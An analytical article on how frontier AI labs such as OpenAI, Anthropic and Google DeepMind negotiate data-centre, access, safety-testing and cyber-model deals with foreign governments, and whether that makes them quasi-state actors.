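# Frontier AI labs as quasi-state actors in international technology deals

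## The deals, the parties and the terms

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2025 they have negotiated directly with foreign governments over data centres, safety testing, and the use of their models by officials and citizens. Some observers call them quasi-state actors, meaning private bodies that do some of what states do in foreign relations, such as granting or withholding a strategic resource. Others see them as instruments of the US government. Another debate is whether the countries that sign with them will gain AI capacity of their own or become dependent on a foreign supplier.

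At the start of November 2026, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then watched OpenAI sign four agreements, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. The agreements were with the Abu Dhabi government, the state oil company ADNOC, the sovereign investor Mubadala and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42. The agreement with the government involves OpenAI most deeply in the work of the state. It provides for converting a set of regulations into machine-readable form so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Officials keep the final decision, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The emirate wants to become the world's first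 "AI-native" government, but so far it has only a single pilot on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

Software companies normally sell to governments through procurement offices. In Abu Dhabi, the crown prince met the supplier's chief executive in person, and part of the product concerned how the state applies its own rules. The ceremony alone proves little about the supplier's quasi-state status, since heads of government also attend ceremonies for airlines' aircraft orders.

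### Compute, training, inference and weights

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called model weights. Training sets these numbers. The system reads enormous quantities of text, predicts what comes next, compares its prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an immense number of times. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The lab can then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the processing that training took, but a service for a whole country's schools or civil servants needs chips that run day and night. This processing capacity is called compute.

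Anyone who has both a model's weights and enough compute can run it without permission. A government with a data centre but no weights must reach an agreement with a lab or use models whose weights are public. A lab can also run a model in a foreign country without sharing the weights. In the Abu Dhabi pilot, Gulf News reported, the computation takes place on chips in UAE data centres, but that alone doesn't show who controls the model. Singapore may get something similar. Anthropic wants to bring its most advanced models "on soil" there but gives no date, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore*.

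Few countries can supply the chips, electricity and engineers for frontier AI alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips on which frontier models run, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Exporters may need a US government licence to ship such chips abroad. Electricity is another limit. The campus that OpenAI and its partners announced for Abu Dhabi has a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most engineers who know how to train a frontier model work for a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China. A rich country can buy some of these things quickly, but hardly all of them. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes AI as critical national infrastructure, on a par with electricity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, but many buyers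 evidently share it.

### Who takes part

A deal to build a data centre usually involves six parties. The lab brings the model and often agrees to use the site. The host government, meaning the foreign government that signs the deal or on whose territory the data centre stands, can offer land, power, permits and sometimes capital. The home government, usually that of the United States, is the one whose law the lab must obey, and it decides whether the chips can be exported. The other three are the chip maker, the developer who builds the site, and the financier who pays for it long before it earns anything. Financiers want to know that somebody will use the capacity, so whether the project goes ahead can depend on an anchor customer, a buyer who commits in advance.

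One company may fill several of these roles. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners in the Abu Dhabi campus and thanks President Trump for making the agreement possible. Under the same arrangement, the UAE was to be an investor as well as the host, helping to fund OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

### Four kinds of deal

Stargate UAE is an infrastructure deal, an agreement to build or use data centres in the host country. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts of the planned one gigawatt to start running in 2026. Infrastructure deals are the most expensive and slowest kind, and they depend most on the home government, because the chips can't be exported without its licences.

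An access deal lets a government, its staff or its citizens use a lab's models. In February 2026, Rwanda signed one with Anthropic in the form of a three-year memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intentions that usually creates no enforceable duties. According to iAfrica's *Anthropic and the Government of Rwanda Sign MOU for AI*, Anthropic will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality, and developers across the government will use its model Claude and the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic will also provide training and credits for using its models. The memorandum incorporates an earlier education agreement that included 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. An access deal can start within weeks and requires no construction in the host country, but the government receives neither model weights nor compute.

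Safety-testing deals differ in that the government wants information about the model more than the model itself. On 1 April 2026 the Australian industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum, and the Australian Government (2026) published the full text. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, a public body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models. It has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in procurement. Anthropic's own announcement makes firmer and more specific promises that are not in the signed text. The company says it will share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

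The most recent kind of deal concerns models with strong cyber capabilities. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, but it can also help attackers break in. When Anthropic unveiled such a model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026, it therefore gave access to only about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

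Japan's government and several of its banks were in the June group. Tokyo had been asking for access, and the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the digital minister welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations" and spoke of a door that had opened.

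Later that month, the US government issued an order restricting a newer version, Mythos 5, and a related model, Fable 5, which led Anthropic to disable both worldwide. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. A lab's deal can therefore depend on its home government's consent even when that government hasn't signed it.

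### From OpenAI for Countries to the present

OpenAI was the first lab to turn such agreements into a standing programme. In January 2025 it had announced Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. On 7 May 2025, in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) offered other governments similar projects "in coordination with the US government". The package combined data centres in the partner country, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, work on security, and a national fund for start-ups. Partner countries would also invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects, and Stargate UAE later became the first partnership.

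In December 2025 the company put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme. He took it to the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month, when eleven countries had signed up, according to *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By then the pitch had changed. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) argued that many countries make too little use of existing AI, and that those that fall behind may find it hard to catch up. A government can address this with school licences and training courses, without building anything. On the same day OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries with partners in eight countries, including Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Estonia was already putting an education version of ChatGPT into secondary schools.

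The programme reached eleven, passing its target of ten, by counting agreements of very different weight. The launch text of May 2025 described "formalized infrastructure collaborations", and by that standard the programme was still some way short of ten in January 2026. The Reuters report named Norway and the UAE as the places where OpenAI was working on data centres, and described the Estonian deal as one about schools.

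The programme has grown since January, when the last available total was published. Singapore joined the education scheme in May 2026, according to *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (OpenAI, 2026). That month, Malta also agreed to give its citizens the paid version of ChatGPT free of charge. Chile became the latest member on 17 November, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). If no country has left, Chile brings the total to at least twelve, and Malta probably makes it thirteen. OpenAI said the Chilean memorandum contains no commitment to invest or buy.

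Anthropic has no programme of comparable breadth and signs agreements country by country. After Rwanda and Australia, it signed a memorandum with Singapore on 13 October 2026 on safety, model evaluation and the adoption of AI. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* places it among several agreements that Singapore made this year, including one with OpenAI in May and a project with Google DeepMind to detect scams on people's devices. Having several suppliers lets a small state compare offers. OpenAI's agreement included about S$300 million and some 200 jobs for an applied AI lab, whereas Anthropic gave no figure, as Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*.

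The other labs have signed fewer deals, or their deals have drawn less notice. Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum with the British government in December 2025. Luxembourg announced a partnership with the French company Mistral in 2025, and El Salvador agreed with Elon Musk's xAI that December to bring its chatbot Grok into public schools. Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025, but Cohere is a Canadian company, so that agreement is domestic industrial policy rather than a deal between a lab and a foreign state. These are only examples, so the short list does not prove that the smaller labs stay out of diplomacy.

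### A four-part test

The term "quasi-state actor" can easily be stretched to cover any large exporter. Four criteria narrow it: whether a company negotiates with governments as their counterpart, whether it can withhold something they need, whether it follows its own foreign policy, and whether it sets rules that others must follow. A lab can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and meeting one does not mean it meets the others.

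A lab's signature beside a minister's is weak evidence that the lab is a government's counterpart. Bargaining over public matters, where price is not the main issue, is better evidence. In October 2026 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said that governments wanted "full transparency immediately" from the major technology firms when something goes wrong. Anthropic's head of policy for the region, Michael Sellitto, committed the company to share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", The Business Times reported, which leaves the company some say over the timing. He also said that the memorandum gives Singapore no access to frontier models before their commercial release.

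A company has the power to withhold a technology from a government only if the government cannot get a substitute in time and the decision belongs to the company. Mythos came close to meeting both conditions in the spring of 2026. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks and governments could not test their defences against it in May. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, received an invitation only later, according to Techzine's coverage of the American restrictions. But substitutes arrive. OpenAI had signalled by June that it would offer Japan a rival model, and on 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* for security teams. The American order in June also undermined the second condition by taking the decision out of Anthropic's hands.

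A company has its own foreign policy if it chooses between countries for reasons that neither its home government's law nor commercial interest dictates. US export controls do not restrict Singapore, and OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to the Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Constantin. Anthropic refuses to provide its frontier models to Chinese companies or the foreign entities they own. These labs share a home government but set different limits, which suggests they have some room for choice. But OpenAI's statement of principles, *Our Approach to Security*, includes the aim of a broad international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI". When a lab's aims match Washington's this closely, an outsider can hardly tell whose policy it is, so the informative cases are those where their aims differ.

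Rule-setting has to mean more than imposing conditions of sale. Anthropic requires every organisation in Project Glasswing to meet its security requirements before it gets the model, but any careful supplier of dangerous goods might do the same. The claim that labs set rules is stronger if regulators, or people who never signed an agreement, have to adapt. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic undertook to follow the government's expectations for data centres in the Australian memorandum, and it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Yet Constantin reported that the EU's AI Office has struggled to get access to frontier models, including Mythos, even though it has legal powers to demand documents and request access. Resisting a regulator falls short of making rules for others, so the European case only partly supports the claim.

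## How a deal is negotiated and what is signed

A large deal between a frontier AI lab and a foreign government can go through six stages. The lab's global affairs team approaches the government, ministers negotiate, the lab's home government clears the exports, the parties sign a memorandum, a joint task force draws up a work plan, and companies and agencies sign contracts for land, power, chips, capacity and licences. The order varies, and small deals skip several stages. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a framework a week before OpenAI and its partners announced their data centre. In Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda months before the British and American governments concluded a technology agreement.

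### The first approach

OpenAI first approached governments through a public offer in May 2025, which invited them to talk to its executives or come forward through their representatives in the United States. Three weeks later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began a tour of the Asia-Pacific region to meet officials and possible private partners. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he told a forum in Malaysia (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). In his metaphor, the host country decides what the model is used for and in which languages, while the model stays with OpenAI. Kwon added that a country could take part without the money for a huge data centre. Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer of G42, suggested on the same panel that governments short of money could use open-source models, which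 anyone can download, for some public services.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, tied the offer to American policy in May 2025, when he said he hoped the Abu Dhabi project would bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails", according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). George Osborne, a former British chancellor, brought OpenAI experience from the government side of negotiations. Anthropic had taken on Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, as an adviser two months before Osborne's appointment, according to AGCC's *Former chancellor George Osborne hired by OpenAI*.

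When OpenAI hired Osborne, it claimed that its programme had engaged with more than 50 countries, according to GMX's *Ex-chancellor George Osbourne joins OpenAI*. Eleven countries had joined by January 2026, about one in five of that total. OpenAI didn't define "engaged", which may mean as little as a single meeting.

At Davos that month, OpenAI also offered to help governments plan for natural disasters. In South Korea, it was exploring a flood-warning system with the state water authority, according to LiFO's *Η OpenAI επιδιώκει να αυξήσει τη χρήση της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of a Reuters report. Such an offer gives even a government with no interest in a data centre a reason to talk to OpenAI.

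At an international AI summit in February, Osborne repeated his warning about falling behind and added that countries without advanced AI could lose skilled workers to other countries. He described the choice as between American and Chinese systems, according to Meta.mk's *Озборн*, which relays a Guardian report. Mark Surman of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rejected the premise that other countries can't build advanced systems. Kevin Degila of Benin's digital agency said his country was already developing systems that combine American, Chinese and local data.

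This dispute affects the bargaining because a minister who believes that delay is harmful and that only two countries can supply the technology has little reason to hold out for better terms. Osborne's warning therefore strengthens OpenAI's position, whether or not it is correct. Benin's approach gives governments an alternative, at least for tasks that don't need the most capable model.

### Talks with ministers

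The lab wants customers, cheap electricity and a place in public services before its rivals get there. The host government wants investment, better services and some control over the technology. It can offer sites, power and millions of potential users in schools and offices.

Competition between hosts gives the lab leverage. In September 2026 Osborne told a conference in Montréal that OpenAI had made no decision about a site but that Canada was "an obvious place to look", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI managing director says Canada an "obvious place" for data centre*. He praised its stability, energy and "can-do attitude". Earlier that month OpenAI and nearly two dozen other companies had signed the Canadian government's non-binding framework for data-centre development.

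Britain had already experienced the other side of this leverage in April, when OpenAI halted its plans for Stargate UK, a group of data-centre sites in north-east England. OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to LBC's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment*. Energy prices had risen during the war with Iran, so the complaint about cost was plausible. But a government can influence both conditions, so OpenAI was also telling ministers what it wanted from them. The opposition's science spokesman, Ben Spencer, quickly used the decision to attack the government, which added to the pressure.

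Hosts also have leverage when they control something scarce. A country with spare electricity and a wealthy state investor can ask for more than a country that wants a few thousand software licences. A smaller buyer can still invite offers from several labs, as Singapore has done, or wait for prices to fall.

### Clearance by the home government

A deal that involves advanced American chips also has to satisfy the US government. In return for export licences, it wants security guarantees, investment in the United States and a larger American share of the world market than China's. It has more leverage than either signatory, because no other supplier can replace Nvidia's best chips if the government refuses a licence.

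In the Emirati case, the host offered security commitments in return for that permission. In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, Washington agreed to help launch a one-gigawatt data centre that would meet "robust US security standards". The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador said that approved Emirati organisations would accept regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments".

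G42 went further and began testing a monitoring system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its chips and lets American partners see the results in real time. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, called the system voluntary, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. However, buyers that need more chips have a strong incentive to agree to such monitoring.

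Clearance also continued long after the signing ceremony. American and Emirati officials later discussed how to make licensing more predictable, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips only in May 2026, a year after the framework. In July, according to the UAE Embassy, the United States moved the UAE into export group A:5, a status for trusted partners. These steps gave Washington repeated chances to ask for more, though the embassy presents them as proof of trust.

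An access deal usually needs no chip exports, so the home government has less to approve. It can still support such a deal, as it did in Chile, or restrict the model afterwards, as it did with Mythos 5.

### The memorandum, the task force and the contracts

A memorandum lets a minister announce a partnership without first finding money in the budget or holding a tender. The lab gets public endorsement and named officials to work with. Each side can learn what the other needs before committing. But neither can go to court if the other loses interest.

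A joint task force then has to turn general aims into projects with dates and people in charge. The host's officials know their own procedures, and the lab's engineers know what the models can do. The better-prepared side gains leverage. A ministry with a clear problem can ask for a solution to it, but one without technical staff may end up choosing from the lab's list of products.

The final contracts involve many more companies than the memorandum. A developer needs rights to the land and a connection to the grid. Somebody must buy the chips, and the operator and the lab must agree on how much capacity the lab will take, for how long and at what price. The state's part can be very large. Supplying power to the planned Abu Dhabi campus is a matter of national planning, because at full size the campus could consume power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's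 AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Contracts for software are simpler. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. One is a five-year agreement that brings its Frontier platform to government, business and education through Inception42, a local company. Inception42 adds consultancy and other services, The National reported. This puts it between OpenAI and its Emirati customers, a position that may be worth more to G42 than a discount. The announcement gave the length of the agreement but no price.

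### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced that Stargate UAE would use one gigawatt of it. G42 would build the data centre and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems and Cisco the networking and security equipment. SoftBank listed itself as a partner but did not describe its role.

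Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 also agreed to pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, and The Decoder also names G42 as the project's funder. This suggests that the Emirati side owns the buildings. The partners' launch statements do not identify the owner of the land, the buildings or the chips. Ownership of the chips matters most because they can cost more than everything around them. The UAE Embassy reports that Emirati companies and funds are buying advanced American semiconductors, but it does not specify which sites they are for.

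Who pays for construction affects later bargaining. When a foreign company builds a mine or a power station with its own money, its leverage usually falls once construction ends, because it can't move the asset. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company pays for the buildings, so OpenAI has less capital at risk and the UAE needs a tenant.

The Emirati side was part state and part company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he chairs the council that oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could therefore settle commercial and political questions with largely the same people. If this deal makes OpenAI a quasi-state actor, G42 fits the description at least as well.

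OpenAI was to be the data centre's first customer, according to a Reuters report relayed by LiFO. The wider campus's compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that every Emirati government agency would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. Both statements can be true if the agencies buy services from the American operators. The agencies would then be customers of a data centre that an Emirati company paid for. The partners announced no share of the capacity for them.

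The first 200 megawatts were to be a working AI cluster by the end of 2026. One of its main purposes was inference for users across the region. OpenAI claimed the full site could serve everyone within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. At the launch, the partners had not settled the terms for the remaining 800 megawatts, according to IEEE ComSoc. By October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt within three years. The UAE Embassy now gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, but that is for the five-gigawatt campus. Khazna was still aiming for 200 megawatts in August, when it told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that it would hand over capacity this year.

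Accounts of the UAE's promise to invest in the United States differ. OpenAI named the American Stargate project as the recipient but gave no amount. Axios reported that the UAE would match every dollar it put into the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, including Stargate. A source told Axios that the total could reach $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion in each region. According to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*, the matching money would go to Stargate itself. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* described a broader duty to match investment in any new data centres in the region.

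The UAE could meet its obligation by financing an American data centre that OpenAI never uses under Axios' account of the deal, but not under Fox Business's. Under both accounts, the UAE has to spend two dollars for each dollar of capacity at home, although the second dollar also buys an asset that may earn a return. The $1.4 trillion figure that often appears beside these numbers comes from a separate ten-year commitment that also covers energy and manufacturing, according to Holland's *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion investment framework in US, White House says*.

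The promise about ChatGPT caused the most confusion. OpenAI wrote that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and that people across the country would have access to its technology. Axios reported that the whole population would get subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. IEEE ComSoc relayed a report that an enhanced version would be free, and The Decoder wrote that ChatGPT would be free. Khaleej Times (2025) checked these reports against OpenAI's wording and found no promise to provide the paid version for free. ChatGPT was already available in the UAE in free and paid versions.

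It is therefore unclear what the sentence added. It specified no product, price or date, and may have referred to a national licence still under negotiation, to wider use in public services, or to little more than goodwill. Malta's agreement makes a firmer promise because it names the paid version.

### OpenAI for Chile

The Chilean memorandum of November 2026 is a much smaller deal, and most of its provisions list things the parties will consider doing. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed it on the sidelines of a conference in California. The American government supports it through a Commerce Department programme that promotes AI exports and includes OpenAI as one of its anchor partners.

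Under its first provision, the parties "will explore" how the science ministry could use AI in its own administrative processes, and OpenAI may help the ministry adopt new models. According to OpenAI, the ministry's staff would also get advice and training.

The second is about civil servants more generally. It could include workshops and courses for people who then train their colleagues. Participants would learn to check a model's output, protect sensitive information and keep humans in charge of the work. These skills are useful in themselves, and some would carry over to a rival's product.

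The parties will look at giving start-ups access to OpenAI's programmes and technology, as well as technical guidance and mentoring. They could also put entrepreneurs in touch with public institutions and universities. The memorandum does not establish a national start-up fund, although OpenAI's original offer to governments in 2025 included one.

A joint task force of ministry and OpenAI staff is expected to choose priorities and write a first work plan. Each activity should have a person in charge, milestones and a measure of success. This is the most practical part of the memorandum, because outsiders could use the plan to check progress if the parties publish it. But the parties will agree separately on the activities, eligibility, resources and access to the technology, and until they do, Chile has no claim to any licences or training places.

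Chile has made no commitment to invest or buy, and any activity must include safeguards for privacy and information security. The country already has an AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, Constantin reported, so its officials have their own projects to bring to the task force. They can also stop after the workshops and buy from another company. OpenAI gains early contact with the officials who may later write the specifications for a tender, which could be valuable but doesn't guarantee a sale.

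### Three British memoranda

Britain published the full text of its memoranda with three labs, so readers can compare the wording. Anthropic signed in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, each with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The memoranda differ in purpose. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about how citizens find government information and services online. It also mentions science, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader and includes private companies, justice, defence and education technology. It is the only one with a section on infrastructure, under which OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres.

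The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) focuses most on science. British researchers are to get priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Google DeepMind will also try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. The company also promised to support the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between the two governments. One aim of that agreement is to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

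The OpenAI memorandum has no clause on data. The Anthropic memorandum lists privacy among its principles and offers to share figures with the government from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models. Google DeepMind's memorandum has the most careful terms, requiring compliance with data protection law and ruling out the processing of personal data between the parties without a separate agreement. It also provides for joint work on which scientific datasets to prepare for AI, for example in fusion energy. Such datasets could be valuable to a lab, and the memorandum does not set the terms of access to them.

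All three labs agreed to work with the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models. Anthropic would continue joint research on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's work with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind went further and agreed to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, although the memorandum doesn't specify whether this means access before release. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that covers shared data, joint publications and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

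None of the three is legally binding, and none is meant to affect future procurement. The Google DeepMind memorandum adds a term of 36 months and excludes any financial commitment. It names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the contracting party, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The firmness of the wording had little to do with what happened next. The department chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers, and Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. A text that gives a company no formal advantage may still help it, because the officials and engineers already know each other. When OpenAI halted Stargate UK, it said it was still delivering on "the commitments under our MOU" to bring AI into public services. OpenAI's memorandum contains few commitments in the ordinary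 sense, and on infrastructure it only provides for exploring options, so the company could stop building without breaching it.

### Which provisions bind

The table sorts typical provisions by their legal force. "Unpublished" terms are those the parties left out of their announcements. They may well be binding, since commercial contracts normally are, but an outsider can't check them.

| Provision | Status | Example |
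|---|---|---|
| Conditions attached to an export licence | Binding under US law | Advanced American chips for the UAE |
| Protection of personal data | Binding under data protection law, with or without a memorandum | Google DeepMind and Britain |
| Purchase of software over several years | Probably binding; price and exit terms unpublished | OpenAI and Inception42, five years |
| Land, power, chips and reserved capacity | Probably binding; terms unpublished | Stargate UAE |
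| Matching investment in the United States | Signed terms unpublished; Axios reported one dollar for each dollar | UAE |
| Nationwide access to a chatbot | Announced without a product, price or date; any further terms unpublished | ChatGPT in the UAE |
| Training for officials and help for start-ups | Non-binding | OpenAI and Chile |
| Joint task force and work plan | Non-binding | OpenAI and Chile |
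| Access to models for a safety institute | Non-binding | Google DeepMind and Britain |
| No advantage in public tenders | Non-binding in the memorandum; procurement law applies separately | Google DeepMind and Britain |

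## The view that labs are powers in their own right

The claim that technology companies rival states is older than the labs' deals with governments. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made it in 2021 about companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon. The scholars Vili Lehdonvirta and Swati Srivastava reached related conclusions by studying online marketplaces and private military contractors, respectively. None of them was writing about agreements like those in Abu Dhabi or Chile, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to frontier labs.

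### Sovereignty over digital space

For nearly 400 years, states have fought the wars, made the laws and controlled the movement of goods and information. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer argues that the internet created a space where states have much less control. Companies own the infrastructure, write the algorithms and decide who may take part, and their power grows as work, politics and shopping move into this space. Bremmer calls this sovereignty, and his main example is how companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without orders from any government, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used.

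Bremmer divides these companies into three groups by what they want. Globalists want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere, nationalists serve their home state, and techno-utopians hope to take over the state's responsibilities. OpenAI is hard to place because it courts governments all over the world, as a globalist would, but its talk of spreading American AI sounds nationalist.

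*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) added a wartime example. Elon Musk's SpaceX supplied Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet within days of the Russian invasion in 2022. Months later, Musk refused to extend the coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval targets because he feared escalation, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. This is a better precedent for the labs than the removal of Trump's accounts, because a government depended on a service and its owner limited it for reasons of foreign policy. Anthropic made a milder choice of this kind when it left most governments waiting for Mythos.

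AI also widens the companies' lead in knowledge and money. According to Bremmer, only a handful of firms have the compute, data and engineers to build advanced models, and they alone understand most of what the models can do. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with the more than $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out military research and sets research spending against investment of every kind. But the private figure is more than thirty times larger, so a wide gap could remain even after large corrections.

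Segal, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". He warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or regulation, but he names no case where this has happened.

### Companies that govern

Amazon, eBay, Upwork and Apple gained power by building platforms where strangers could trade safely, as Lehdonvirta (2022) explains in *Cloud Empires*. The early internet was full of swindlers, and buyers had little reason to trust people they didn't know. To run their marketplaces, the companies had to make rules, settle disputes and throw out cheats, as legislatures, courts and police do elsewhere. Early enthusiasts had hoped and expected that the internet would instead make centralised authorities obsolete, Lehdonvirta (2023) recalls in *The Great Betrayal*.

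He compares the owners of these platforms to autocrats because they answer to almost nobody and their subjects can't leave. An unhappy merchant or worker usually has no equivalent platform to go to, according to PHBS's *Cloud Empires* (2022), a business school's summary of his book. Everyone on the platform has agreed to its terms, but that means little when they would lose their livelihood by refusing.

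A lab also writes rules for its users and can suspend those who break them. But a government has more choice than a merchant on Amazon. Singapore deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it could drop one of them and still run its ministries. Lehdonvirta's account would fit labs better if a government built its services around one lab's models and then found it too expensive to switch. Whether this is happening in Abu Dhabi depends partly on whether rival models can use its machine-readable regulations.

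### Hybrid sovereignty

In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Srivastava questions whether sovereign power was ever purely public. The book opens with the killing of seventeen Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, in 2007. The gunmen were Americans working for Blackwater, a company with a State Department contract to protect diplomats. A private firm was using armed force, the power people most readily associate with the state, on the state's behalf.

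In the book's *Introduction* (2022), Srivastava distinguishes "Idealized Sovereignty", in which authority is public and indivisible, from "Lived Sovereignty", in which public and private bodies exercise power together. She divides these shared arrangements into contractual, institutional and shadow forms, based on how formal and how public the relationship is. OpenAI's five-year agreement in Abu Dhabi looks contractual, and its planned task force with Chile's science ministry is closer to the institutional form. Shadow relations mostly go unnoticed by the public, so the labs' announcements can't show how common they are.

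Srivastava's theory helps explain the Abu Dhabi pilot. In the idealised version, officials decide on every permit and OpenAI merely supplies a tool. In practice, the model may influence which applications look suspicious and which rules seem relevant, so a company takes part in an act of government without holding any authority. The theory therefore supports a more modest claim than Bremmer's, that a lab can share in sovereign power without becoming a rival sovereign. But it also covers security guards and many other contractors, so it doesn't show that labs are unusual.

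### The chartered trading companies

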